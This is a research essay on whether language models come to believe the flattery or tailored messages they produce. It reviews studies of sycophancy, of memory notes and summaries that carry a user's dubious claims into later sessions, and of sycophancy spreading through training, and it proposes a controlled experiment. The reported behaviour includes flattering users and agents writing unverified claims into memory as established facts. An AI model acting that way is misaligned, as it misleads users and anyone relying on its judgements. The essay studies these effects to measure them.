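Presenting the user as the author also makes the comparison harder to interpret. A user who pastes in 600 words of praise for Putin appears to admire him, and Atwell and colleagues found that models give a user's beliefs extra weight. GPT-4o could have followed the user's essay out of sycophancy and its own essay for another reason, yet given similar ratings. An essay from a newspaper archive would have been a cleaner comparison.

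Lehr and colleagues responded in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025). They reject the charge that they had treated GPT-4o as a person, since they had written that it mimics cognitive dissonance, and they present new data that they say invalidate the evidence in the letter. Even without those data, the part of the original claim that depends on choice still stands, because the letter never tested it. But a supplied essay can produce the same kind of shift, which makes the part that rests on the first study alone much weaker.

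Part of the argument is over the term "cognitive dissonance". *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) uses it for a different situation, in which a model gives a position on a health claim and is then shown a counterclaim. A model that changes its answer there may simply be responding to evidence.

### When a model sees its own answer

An essay can influence a model through its arguments and tone, so it is hard to tell how much of its influence comes from who wrote it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using one-letter answers.

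The researchers asked the model Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was a city's latitude. They then showed it advice that supposedly came from another model with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. Because they had invented this adviser, they could control whether the advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Gemma could then keep or change its answer.

The researchers left Gemma's first answer visible in the conversation in half of the tests and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. People can't forget a decision on request, but a model has no record of its answer once someone removes it from the context window.

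Gemma changed its earlier answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer.

Random sampling may explain some of this gap. The model chose its words partly at random, so it could give a different answer the second time without reconsidering. If it gives one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%, two independent attempts will differ in 42% of cases. Showing the model its first answer may reduce these differences only because the second answer is no longer an independent draw. But the researchers also measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters, which don't depend on the draw. Seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

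Kumaran and colleagues then tested other explanations. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Test | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Main experiment, contrary advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Visible answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

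The test with invented cities put the facts in the prompt too, to check whether models favor the visible answer only because they give more weight to the prompt than to what they learned in training. The bias was about as strong as before.

Another possibility is that the model copies the visible letter without reconsidering the question. To test this, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and swapped its answer for the wrong one. The model changed the false answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was the correct one it had given, so it was reconsidering the question. But it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time despite never having given it, so an answer counts as the model's "own" if the conversation labels it that way.

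The last row of the table is the most important. When the researchers kept the visible answer the same but said it came from a different model of similar size, seeing it no longer made Gemma more likely to stick with it.

That result is slightly puzzling, because a similar model's answer is some evidence about a city's latitude and should have had a little influence. It had none, which suggests that the new label may have done more than remove the model's preference for its own answer, perhaps by prompting it to work the question out afresh. The researchers ran the attribution test on one kind of question, and it is worth repeating on others.

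GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. But Gemma gave far too much weight to contrary advice. When its first answer was hidden, it moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, while its response to agreeing advice was close to correct. A model can therefore stick too closely to its earlier answer and also abandon it too quickly when criticised. Which tendency is stronger will depend on how forcefully the user disagrees.

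### How both results can be right

Cummins and colleagues found that text sways a model whoever wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model sticks to a visible answer only if the answer is labelled as its own. These results are compatible if a text's content and the label saying who wrote it have separate effects.

The authorship label could matter less with a long essay in praise of Putin, which has plenty of content to influence the model, than with a single-letter answer, which has almost none. When the teams credited the text to someone other than the model, one chose a user, whose opinion carries extra weight, and the other chose an unnamed model, whose answer apparently carried very little. The difference in tasks may also matter, because Kumaran and colleagues gave the model the option to change its answer, which makes keeping it the default, whereas GPT-4o rated Putin for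 the first time after the essay.

*Who Flips?* (2026) comes close to a direct test. Seven models answered questions and then read a full argument against their answer. The argument was the same in both conditions, but in one it was anonymous, and in the other the researchers told the model that it had produced the argument itself in an earlier session. Every model changed its answer more often when told the argument was its own. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points, but for Llama-3.1-8B it was only 0.5 points.

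Here the label moved models away from the answer they had just given. This counts against the idea that the own-authorship effect is only stubbornness, and suggests that models give extra weight to whatever the conversation attributes to them. But the comparison was with an anonymous argument, so naming any author might have had some of the same effect.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) attributed positions on moral dilemmas to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. None of the eight models tested was more committed to a position when it was attributed to the user than when it was attributed to the model itself. Most models had about 120 trials per condition, so the study could have missed modest differences. Authorship seems to matter in training too. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training on the same sentences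 changed models more when they were written as the model's own replies than when they were written as another person's thoughts.

Together, these studies make an own-authorship effect likely, though its size is uncertain. For anything as long as an essay, the content probably matters more than the label saying who wrote it.

### Simulated participants

If a model does follow its own statements, we can ask which theory of attitude change describes it. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, started from the theories instead and built simulated people who follow them. All the characters ran on the model Gemma 2, and each had its own personality and memories.

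One kind of character followed Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. At each step, the program prompted the model to summarise the character's situation, list some of their attitudes and beliefs, and look for contradictions. If it found an important one, it generated three ways to resolve it, selected the most plausible and added that to the character's memory. A second kind followed a theory by Elliot Aronson and looked only for contradictions that threatened the character's view of themselves as moral or competent. A third followed Bem and inferred the character's attitudes from their behaviour. A fourth, the baseline, had none of these steps.

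One simulation repeated Festinger and Carlsmith's dull-task experiment with a payment of $5. The researchers also simulated a difficult choice between items and the expectation of an unpleasant experience.

Simulations of each of the three theories reproduced the attitude shifts found in the original experiments with people, while the baseline characters showed none. Since all three worked, the results do little to show which theory is right. It is also unsurprising that a character changes its attitude when the program instructs the model to find a contradiction, resolve it and remember the resolution. The researchers also adjusted the simulations by hand until the effects were stable. For example, in early versions every character waited in a café before the experiment, which created unwanted conflicts for characters whose personalities did not suit it.

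The baseline is more informative because it appears to contradict the Putin studies. GPT-4o shifted its ratings without being told to look for contradictions, while Gemma 2 did not shift. But the tasks were very different. GPT-4o wrote 600 words of argument and then gave its own view, whereas Gemma 2 played a character who told a small lie. The researchers had also tuned the settings to suit the theories, so the settings may be a poor test of what a model does without a theory. At most, the result shows that a model does not always change its stated attitude to match what it has just said.

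### A message for an audience, then a private answer

None of these experiments reproduces the one about Michael and Armin. A search of preprints found no study in which a model tailored a message to an audience's known attitude and then gave its own judgment after the audience had gone.

The Putin studies come closest, but the researchers told GPT-4o only which essay they needed, not what they or their readers thought of Putin, so it had no attitude to tune to. The same user then asked for the ratings, so GPT-4o was still addressing the same audience when it gave them. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the first answer was not tailored to anyone.

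It would be surprising if a tailored message didn't affect a model's later answers in the same conversation, since the message would stay in the context window, labelled as the model's own. Nobody knows whether the reason for tailoring it would matter. It seems to matter for people, since those who slanted their messages for money or for fun showed essentially no recall bias. The nearest result for a model comes from GPT-4o, where most of the shift remained when researchers told it to write the essay instead of giving it a choice. If that holds for tailored messages, a model's later answers would move towards its own flattery even when it had been told to flatter, a situation in which people seem to be largely protected from this bias.

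Telling a model to disregard its earlier answer doesn't reliably stop that answer from affecting later ones. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard an essay it had written and give its true view, but the essay still moved its ratings. A user who wants a second opinion on a business plan the model has already praised would do better to ask again without the praise in the context window.

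## Can a tailored statement affect a model after the conversation ends?

By default, a tailored statement can't affect a model after the conversation ends. If a model flatters a business plan on Monday and the user opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the weights are the same as before and the context window is empty, so nothing of the praise remains. The model may well praise the plan again, but that would come from the same tendency to flatter rather than from Monday's praise. People who tailor a statement can still show recall bias two weeks later.

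There are two ways a tailored statement can affect a model after the conversation ends. Software can save text from the conversation and put it into a new context window, or a developer can train the model on the conversation.

### Facts about the user and conclusions of the model

Suppose a user shares a plan for a second bakery with a model that has a memory feature. The feature might save "The user is proud of their plan for a second bakery", which is a fact about the user. If that note leads to a kind review next week, the model is tuning to its audience again. The feature might instead save "The plan for the second bakery is strong", which is a conclusion the model reached, and only the influence of that conclusion counts as carryover.

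ChatGPT's memory seems to consist largely of notes about users. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from people who donated their ChatGPT data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request. About 84% were based directly on what the user had told it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. These figures don't show how often ChatGPT saved its own judgments.

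Notes about a user can make a model agree with that user more, as the profiles in Jain and colleagues' study did. In *PersistBench* (2026), removing such notes made five models substantially less sycophantic, although they still failed about 30% of the time.

### When an agent writes down the user's claim

After a model accepts a user's claim, the claim can also end up in its notes. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* using personal agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks and keeps notes for later. They ran 16 models in two such programs. In each task, the user made a dubious claim during a short chat. The researchers then deleted the conversation but kept the notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

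In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never the right response to clutter, and called their alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent noted that the user preferred this method. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, the agent told the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so part of this gap may come from their saving claims they were already inclined to accept. The gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task, so differences in how persuasive the claims were can't explain all of it.

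Preventing the agent from saving the claim is a better test of whether the note matters. With the model MiniMax-M3 in one of the programs, a strong instruction against saving cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%, and reliance on the claim fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. Having fewer saved notes doesn't explain the whole fall in reliance. Even if a note made reliance 32.5 percentage points more likely, avoiding notes in 8.6% of runs should lower the overall rate by only about 3 points. The instruction may also have made the agent more sceptical of the claim, or more careful in the notes it still wrote.

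Agents often changed the claim as they wrote it down. In 38.8% of runs they gave it more authority than the user did, for instance by recording a passing opinion as a stable preference or a fact. In 25% they left out its source. A note that begins as a fact about the user can therefore come to look like an established conclusion.

The newest models in the study relied on users' claims much less, but saving a claim still raised the rate from 16.8% to 40.8%. Taking the claim back in conversation helped only a little. For MiniMax-M3, it lowered reliance from 36.3% to 33.6% on questions in the same subject area, while asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered it to 30.3%.

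### The bakery plan in a summary

Suppose the user says on Monday that they love the bakery plan, and the model replies that it looks strong, provided the rent comes down. The software summarises the conversation, and Tuesday's session starts from that summary. The flattery carries over only if the summary keeps the favourable verdict and the model relies on that verdict.

Summaries lose a lot of information. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 project requirements in a long conversation and had it summarised three times, with more work in between. Only 46% of the requirements survived. Firm statements can also soften. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that requirements turned into caveats when agents passed work to one another. So "strong" might become "promising" or disappear.

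Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a model to turn conversations into stored facts. In one test, a conversation mentioned that Alice had become an administrator of a computer system, but not that she later lost those rights. Both products stored her promotion as a plain fact, with no sign that it might be out of date. An agent that read the note then wrongly approved 69% of access requests with one product and 75% with the other.

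Kwon also varied the wording of the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly approved 81% of requests when the note stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, and none when the note included "probably". Naming a user as the source made little difference in four of the five models. These were small, hand-built tests, so the exact rates are a poor guide to other settings. But the same kind of rewriting could turn "strong, provided the rent comes down" into "strong", and Tuesday's model would have no evidence that the condition ever existed.

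In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) come closest to testing what happens when one model passes a slanted verdict to another. They asked chains of three agents whether voters should remove each of 32 Taiwanese officials from office. All the agents read the same official evidence, but only the first also read ten social media comments, most of which favoured removal. Each agent passed its verdict and reasons to the next.

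The comments moved the first agent's verdict by 0.171 towards removal, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second agent's verdict moved by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, although neither had seen the comments. When a verdict differed from the one the next agent would have reached from the evidence alone, that agent often moved part of the way back towards its evidence-only verdict.

Most of the influence came from the reasons. The later agents' verdicts differed from the views they formed from the evidence alone by an average of 0.097 when they received both the verdict and the reasons, 0.067 when they received only the reasons, and 0.021 when they received only the verdict and a confidence rating. A summary that explains why the bakery plan is strong may therefore sway Tuesday's model more than a score of 8 out of 10 with no explanation.

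Tuesday's model may also be in a worse position than these agents, which could all check the verdict against the evidence. The model can do the same if the user pastes in the plan again, but not if it has only the summary. However, the slant in this experiment came from comments about the officials, not from an attempt to suit a listener.

Once a wrong entry is in memory, it tends to stay. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in agents' memories and found that 80% of the distorted entries were still there at the end of the dialogue. Deleting the entry may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape an agent's actions, which the agent records and later uses to infer the same rule again. The paper's evidence that this happens is correlational. If Tuesday's model writes an expansion budget on the assumption that the plan is strong,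 a later summary of the budget could restore that verdict after someone has deleted it.

Wang and colleagues also compared agents that stored records of past attempts with agents that stored rules inferred from them. Averaged over three models and three sets of tasks, the agents with records succeeded 53.5% of the time and those with rules 49.0%. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. In the bakery example, that record would include the user's enthusiasm and the remark about the rent as well as the flattering reply, so a later reader would have grounds to discount the praise.

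Researchers have tested the steps separately, but none of these studies followed a model from flattering a user to giving a neutral judgement in a new session. Carryover through a summary is very plausible, but its size is unknown.

### Training on first-person replies

Developers often train models on model-written text, some of which may come from real conversations. The most detailed evidence on what such training can do comes from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, an October 2026 paper. It tested the idea from cognitive behavioural therapy that a person's core belief about themselves shapes how they react, what they notice and how they explain events.

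The researchers chose six beliefs in opposite pairs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers then took ten open-weight models and trained a separate copy of each one on each set of reactions.

The models were tested with a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The main analysis left out questions that resembled the training material and covered five other kinds: how the models described themselves, what rules they lived by, how they coped, what they noticed or remembered, and how they explained events.

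Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, and the shift appeared in all ten models and for all five kinds of question. Training affected which belief the models chose, not only whether their replies were positive or negative. When a model chose a reply with the same positive or negative tone as its trained belief, it chose the trained belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance. The exception was "unlovable", where training increased "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones.

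The training had cast the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. The researchers repeated the test with a standard assistant prompt and with no such prompt. The preference for the trained belief over others of the same tone held in all 30 combinations of model and setting, although the shift in the new settings was only 44% to 88% as large as in the original one.

Some behaviour also changed in five sets of trained models. Models trained to seem incapable answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained to seem capable, on questions that both groups answered correctly when they had to choose an answer. Models trained to seem worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than those trained to seem worthy. Conformity, the measure closest to sycophancy, did not change.

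The researchers also presented the same sentences in different ways. The table shows the average shift towards the trained belief, in percentage points.

| Training sentences presented as | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
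| Examples on a worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The sentences had the largest effect when presented as the model's own replies, as expected from an own-authorship effect. But they had at least three-quarters of that effect when presented as another person's thoughts, and a smaller effect still when presented as the model's own thought record. Most of the shift therefore came from the content, as it seems to within a conversation.

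GPT-4o wrote the replies, so this did not test whether a model learns from its own statements. Each set of replies also expressed a single belief, and mixing in replies that expressed another belief weakened the effect. A model that tunes to its audiences would praise something to some users and criticize it to others, so it might not learn any one opinion from its conversations, although its replies would all agree with the user.

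### Does trained sycophancy spread to other topics?

A tailored statement can affect a model later if the model is trained on it, even when every reply in the training data is correct. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, the user proposed a correct answer and asked the model to confirm it. After training, the model confirmed more wrong answers, even though it gave the correct answer when asked directly. This extended to other areas of mathematics, capital cities and medical advice. The effect was stronger in mathematics than elsewhere, and it varied a lot between training runs.

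Training can make a model more sycophantic even when the data contains no obvious agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a stage of training in which OLMo-3-7B learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pressure rose from 12% to 32%, although the researchers found no examples in the data of a model giving in to a user.

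The cause seems to have been the difference between the models that wrote the replies. In about half of the pairs, the preferred reply came from Qwen3-32B, which gave in to users far more often than the small model that wrote the rejected reply. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies produced a rate of 0.6%. Removing flattering replies from the training data may therefore not stop a sycophantic model from passing on the tendency.

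None of these experiments tested whether training on flattery changes how a model evaluates the thing it flattered. Training on one conversation about a bakery would probably have almost no effect on how the model evaluates that bakery. Training on many similar conversations could make it more likely to praise plans of any kind.

The prompt paired with a reply in training also affects what the model learns from it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used similar data on common divisors but added an instruction to the training prompts, such as to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Most instructions of this kind reduced sycophancy afterwards, both on the trained problems and on other tasks. This resembles the result with paid speakers, who had an outside reason for what they said and showed no recall bias. But replacing "behave" with "respond" made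 the instruction much less effective. Both versions give the model the same reason to agree, so the reason alone can't explain the result.

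## How could these effects be measured in language models?

To test for carryover, a researcher can have a model tune a message to an audience, then ask for the model's own judgement once the audience has gone. Almost any account of language models predicts that this judgement will lean towards the message if it is still in the context window, so the test must include conditions under which the competing explanations predict different results.

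### Predictions that could fail

People's recall bias nearly vanished when they tuned a message to earn money in the 2008 experiment, and when they heard that the audience had failed to identify the target in the 2005 one. The bias also tended to be weaker when people had less reason to trust the audience. If models resemble people, carryover should shrink under the same conditions. But if carryover comes only from text in the context window, the same words should have about the same effect regardless of why the model wrote them.

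| Change to the experiment | If models resemble people | If text in the context window is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model tunes its message for a reward | Carryover nearly disappears | Carryover hardly changes |
| The audience rejects the message | Carryover nearly disappears | Carryover hardly changes |
| The audience seems a poor judge of people | Carryover shrinks | Carryover hardly changes |

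Researchers can't reward a model with money, but they can tell it that its score depends only on how much the audience likes the description. Paid speakers slanted their messages more than other speakers did, which makes the groups harder to compare. Researchers can avoid this problem with a model by placing the same message in two conversations, one with ordinary instructions and one that offers the reward. The model has no separate memory of writing the message, so any difference between its later judgements must come from the instructions.

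Researchers should decide in advance which results would count against each prediction. In the 2005 experiment, the gap in recall after a failure was 11% of the gap after a success. One possible rule is that the human-like prediction fails if rejection removes less than half of the carryover, and the context-window prediction fails if rejection removes more than a fifth. A drop of a third would count against both predictions and suggest that each explanation is partly right.

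Even a large drop in carryover after rejection would not show that a model experiences anything like shared reality. Shapira and colleagues found that models follow a source more as its stated accuracy rises, so a model might discount a rejected message only because the rejection suggests the description was poor. To check this, researchers could tell the model in some conversations that a network fault deleted the message before anyone read it. If carryover persists after the fault but not after the rejection, the model is probably responding to what the rejection implies about the description.

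### The procedure

The experiment can follow the one about Michael and Armin quite closely:

1. The model reads a short description of an invented person, Nadia. Each passage supports a flattering and an unflattering reading about equally well. For example, "Nadia rewrote the team's report overnight without asking anyone" could make her conscientious or overbearing.
2. The researcher mentions in passing that Owen, who knows Nadia, likes her, or that he does not.
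3. The model describes Nadia to Owen without naming her, so that he can try to pick her out from a group.
4. In the conversations that test feedback, the model learns whether Owen succeeded.
5. The researcher says that Owen has left, and introduces a reader who has never met Nadia and has no opinion of her.
6. The model rates Nadia for this reader from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). It also gives the probability that the flattering reading of each passage is the better one.

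The descriptions given to models should be new, because the one about Michael and his coupons is probably in their training data. Echterhoff and colleagues checked that their descriptions were ambiguous by testing them on 40 people. Researchers can do the same with each model by asking it, in fresh conversations, to choose between the two readings of a description, and keeping the descriptions on which its answers split about evenly.

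Ambiguous passages should also make carryover easier to detect. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments and meals. The models gave each verdict either in a fresh conversation or after earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts shifted the later ones by 0.36 standard deviations on items the model had been uncertain about in fresh conversations, and by 0.15 on items it had always answered the same way.

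The experiment needs two opposed audiences because a request that mentions no audience may not be neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models political survey questions and varied only what the asker said about themselves. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans', and how often the models inferred that the asker wanted the answer Democrats prefer.

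| Person asking | Answers closer to Democrats' | Expected to want the Democrats' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

On a finer measure of the answers, the shift for the conservative was about eight times the shift for the progressive. The models already predicted that the undescribed person would want the Democrats' answer, so they had less room to move in that direction. Comparing each audience with the undescribed one can therefore make models appear to adapt mainly to conservatives. Comparing the two opposed audiences directly avoids this problem.

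The researcher can use the same question to check whether the model still treats Owen as its reader. In a separate branch of the conversation, the researcher asks who will read the next answer and what that reader would like to hear. If the model answers that the new reader likes Nadia, it may still be tuning to Owen, and its judgement is not a clean measure of carryover.

Researchers should also ask models for probabilities directly. When Atwell and colleagues instead asked models how many times out of ten they would give a certain answer, the estimates were less consistent with Bayes' rule, with an average error of 0.430 compared with 0.306 for direct questions.

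### Why free recall is a poor test

In the human experiments, people had to reconstruct the essay from memory, but a model can copy the description of Nadia word for word if the description is still in the context window. Perfect recall would then show only that the model can copy, and the model might still call Nadia overbearing when asked for a judgement.

Removing the description creates the opposite problem, because the model's slanted message would be its only information about Nadia. Anything it "remembered" would have to come from that message or from guesswork, so it would show a bias even if it treated every source fairly.

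People may find it easier to correct a rating for bias than to correct a memory. The same could be true of a model, which is a reason to ask it about individual passages as well as the overall rating. Testing recall is still useful for checking that the model can find the original text.

### Controls

The model's later judgement might lean towards Owen's view because the context reveals his attitude, contains a slanted message, or presents that message as the model's own. Researchers can separate these influences by changing what is in the context window when the model gives its judgement, while keeping the description of Nadia in every condition.

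| Condition | What else the model sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Own message | Owen's attitude and the model's message | Measures total carryover |
| Another writer | Owen's attitude and the same message, credited to someone else | Removes the model's authorship |
| Attitude only | Owen's attitude, but no message | Measures the effect of the attitude alone |
| Message hidden | Owen's attitude and a blank where the message was | Checks whether having written a message matters when its words are gone |
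| Fresh conversation | Nothing | Gives the model's ordinary judgement |
| Two audiences | Two opposed attitudes and a message to each | Tests which message or audience has more influence |

The condition with another writer needs the most care. The words should be identical, and the prompt should state that the writer had only the same description to work from. Otherwise the model could reasonably infer that the writer knew more about Nadia. The writer also should not be the user, since models give users' opinions extra weight.

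*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a label can matter. The researchers asked ten models to choose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a list of 200, and then to rate the sets. The elements were already written, so no model could recognise its own writing style. The researchers matched sets that a model had rated about equally without labels, then labelled each set as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of which model had chosen it.

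Sets with the "own" label scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, and who had actually chosen them made no significant difference. Compared with ratings given without labels, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them. Because crediting a message to someone else may also change its rating, the experiment should include a version that names no writer. Researchers could also copy this design by putting another model's message where the model's own would normally appear, which would separate the effect of the label from any effect of a familiar style.

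Hiding the message follows Kumaran and colleagues, who replaced a model's first answer with "xx". The result should match the attitude-only condition, because nothing else of the message remains. If it doesn't, the placeholder may be affecting the model, or part of the message may remain elsewhere. Many models write out reasoning before they reply, so researchers must also delete any reasoning that the software keeps.

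In the two-audience condition, the model writes to an admirer and a critic in the same conversation, with the admirer first in half of the runs. If only the text matters, the two messages should roughly cancel out, unless the model gives more weight to the latest one. Researchers can then tell the model that one audience identified Nadia and the other failed. People in the Columbia experiment moved towards the successful audience's view, whichever message they had written first.

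Another check is to ask the model about somebody the messages never mentioned. If praising Nadia also raises the model's opinion of a stranger, some of the apparent carryover is a general change in tone. Temkit's models changed their verdicts after judging other items, by about five percentage points on average. Temkit describes this as a shift towards the earlier verdicts, but by the paper's own formula, the negative scores it reports would mean a shift away from them, so the direction is uncertain.

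### From scores to measures

The amount of audience tuning, $T$, is the difference in tone between messages to an audience that likes the target and messages to one that does not. Carryover, $C$, is the same difference in the later judgements:

$$T = \bar{m}_{\text{like}} - \bar{m}_{\text{dislike}}, \qquad C = \bar{j}_{\text{like}} - \bar{j}_{\text{dislike}}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average score of the messages and $\bar{j}$ is the average score of the judgements. Scorers should rate how favourably the messages describe Nadia and ignore how friendly they are to Owen. Otherwise $T$ would mix changes in what the messages say about Nadia with changes in their tone towards Owen.

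The own-authorship effect, $A$, is the carryover from the model's own message minus the carryover from the same message credited to another writer:

$$A = C_{\text{own}} - C_{\text{other}}$$

The effect appears only if the label makes the model's judgements follow the message's slant more closely. A general preference for its own work would raise the judgements for both audiences equally and cancel out of $C$.

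Using the condition with the attitude alone as well, researchers can split total carryover into three parts:

$$C_{\text{own}} = C_{\text{attitude}} + (C_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{attitude}}) + (C_{\text{own}} - C_{\text{other}})$$

The following figures are invented to show how this works.

| Invented scores | Owen likes Nadia | Owen dislikes Nadia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1.7 | −1.5 | 3.2 |
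| Judgement, own message | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| Judgement, another writer | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Judgement, attitude only | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

In this example $T$ is 3.2 and $C$ is 1.5. Knowing Owen's attitude accounts for 0.3 of the carryover, reading the slanted text adds 0.8 (1.1 − 0.3), and authorship adds 0.4 (1.5 − 1.1). A researcher who tested only the model's own messages would have measured a gap of 1.5 and might have attributed all of it to a saying-is-believing effect, even though only 27% of it (0.4 of the 1.5) depended on who wrote the message.

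If the model rated Nadia at 0.1 in a fresh conversation, writing to an admirer raised her rating by 0.7 and writing to a critic lowered it by 0.8. Comparing against a fresh conversation matters because the two effects may differ in size. In Temkit's experiment, mostly negative histories had about one and a half times as much influence as mostly positive ones.

The three parts add up by definition, but they may not be independent causes. A message that praises Nadia also reveals what Owen thinks of her, so reading it might have had more effect if the model had not already been told his attitude. Researchers could test this by showing some models the message without telling them his attitude.

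Another useful measure is the share of the variance in answers that is due to the audience:

$$S = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{audience}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{audience}} + \sigma^2_{\text{other}}}$$

The denominator includes variation from the descriptions, the wording of the prompt and chance. With two equally common audiences, the variance due to the audience is the square of half the gap. For the messages in the invented example, that is 1.6², or 2.56. If messages to the same audience also had a standard deviation of 1.6, the audience would account for half of the variance. The same calculation works for verdicts given to different users, so $S$ can also measure cross-audience inconsistency.

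However, $S$ depends on how much the answers vary for other reasons. A model that gives nearly identical answers every time could have a high $S$ even if the audience shifted its answers by only a tenth of a point. Researchers should therefore report the gap in scale points alongside $S$.

### Comparing models with people

The ratio $C/T$ measures how much of the slant in the messages reappears later, and is 0.47 in the invented example. In the 2005 experiment, the messages differed by 1.86 points, and recall differed by 1.47 after a success and 0.16 after a failure, so the ratios are about 0.79 and 0.09. Both ratios use the average message difference across all the students, because the two feedback groups had tuned to a similar extent.

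The students recalled an essay, whereas the model gave a judgement, so we can't conclude that the invented model has 60% of a person's saying-is-believing effect. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that researchers must show that a test measures the same thing in people and models before they compare average scores. The human ratio also varies, and was about 0.44 under the standard instructions in 2008.

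The change in the ratio between conditions is more informative. Suppose Owen rejects the message and the invented model's carryover falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Its ratio would fall only from 0.47 to 0.44, as the context-window explanation predicts. If carryover instead fell to 0.2, the ratio would fall to 0.06, and the model would look much more like the students.

The ratio is unreliable when a model barely tunes, because small errors in $T$ then change the ratio a lot. Researchers should report $T$ and $C$ separately and calculate the ratio only when $T$ is clearly above zero.

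The correlation between messages and later judgements cannot replace these measures either. In the 2005 experiment, that correlation was .63 after a success and .49 after a failure, even though the audience's attitude had almost no effect on recall after a failure. The students' private opinions of Michael probably influenced both their messages and their recall.

### What the Pander Score already measures

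Researchers can build on *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026), which measures how closely a model's expressed belief follows the belief its user seems to hold. Botas et al. took 349 claims about subjects such as nutrition, history and the paranormal, and had two models write roughly 32 prompts for each claim, some from apparent believers and some from sceptics. The same two models then estimated how likely the claim seemed to be true according to each prompt and each reply.

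For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

$$\operatorname{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(v) + \epsilon$$

Here $v$ is the probability that the user's prompt conveys, $c$ is the probability that the model's reply conveys, and $\operatorname{logit}$ converts each to log-odds. The slope $\beta$ measures how far the reply moves when the user's apparent belief moves. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. If the score is 20 and two users seem to put the probability of a claim at 27% and 73%, the model's replies to them might convey 45% and 55%.

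The table shows some of the results from August 2026. In conversational prompts the user mainly wants an answer, and in instructional prompts they give the model a task, such as drafting a memo that takes the claim for granted.

| Model | Conversation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
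| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models scored higher on instructions than in conversation, even though the researchers kept only prompts for which the truth of the claim mattered. The request to describe Nadia to Owen is also an instruction, so a low conversational score is not a reason to leave a model out of the experiment, since the model might still tune its message a lot.
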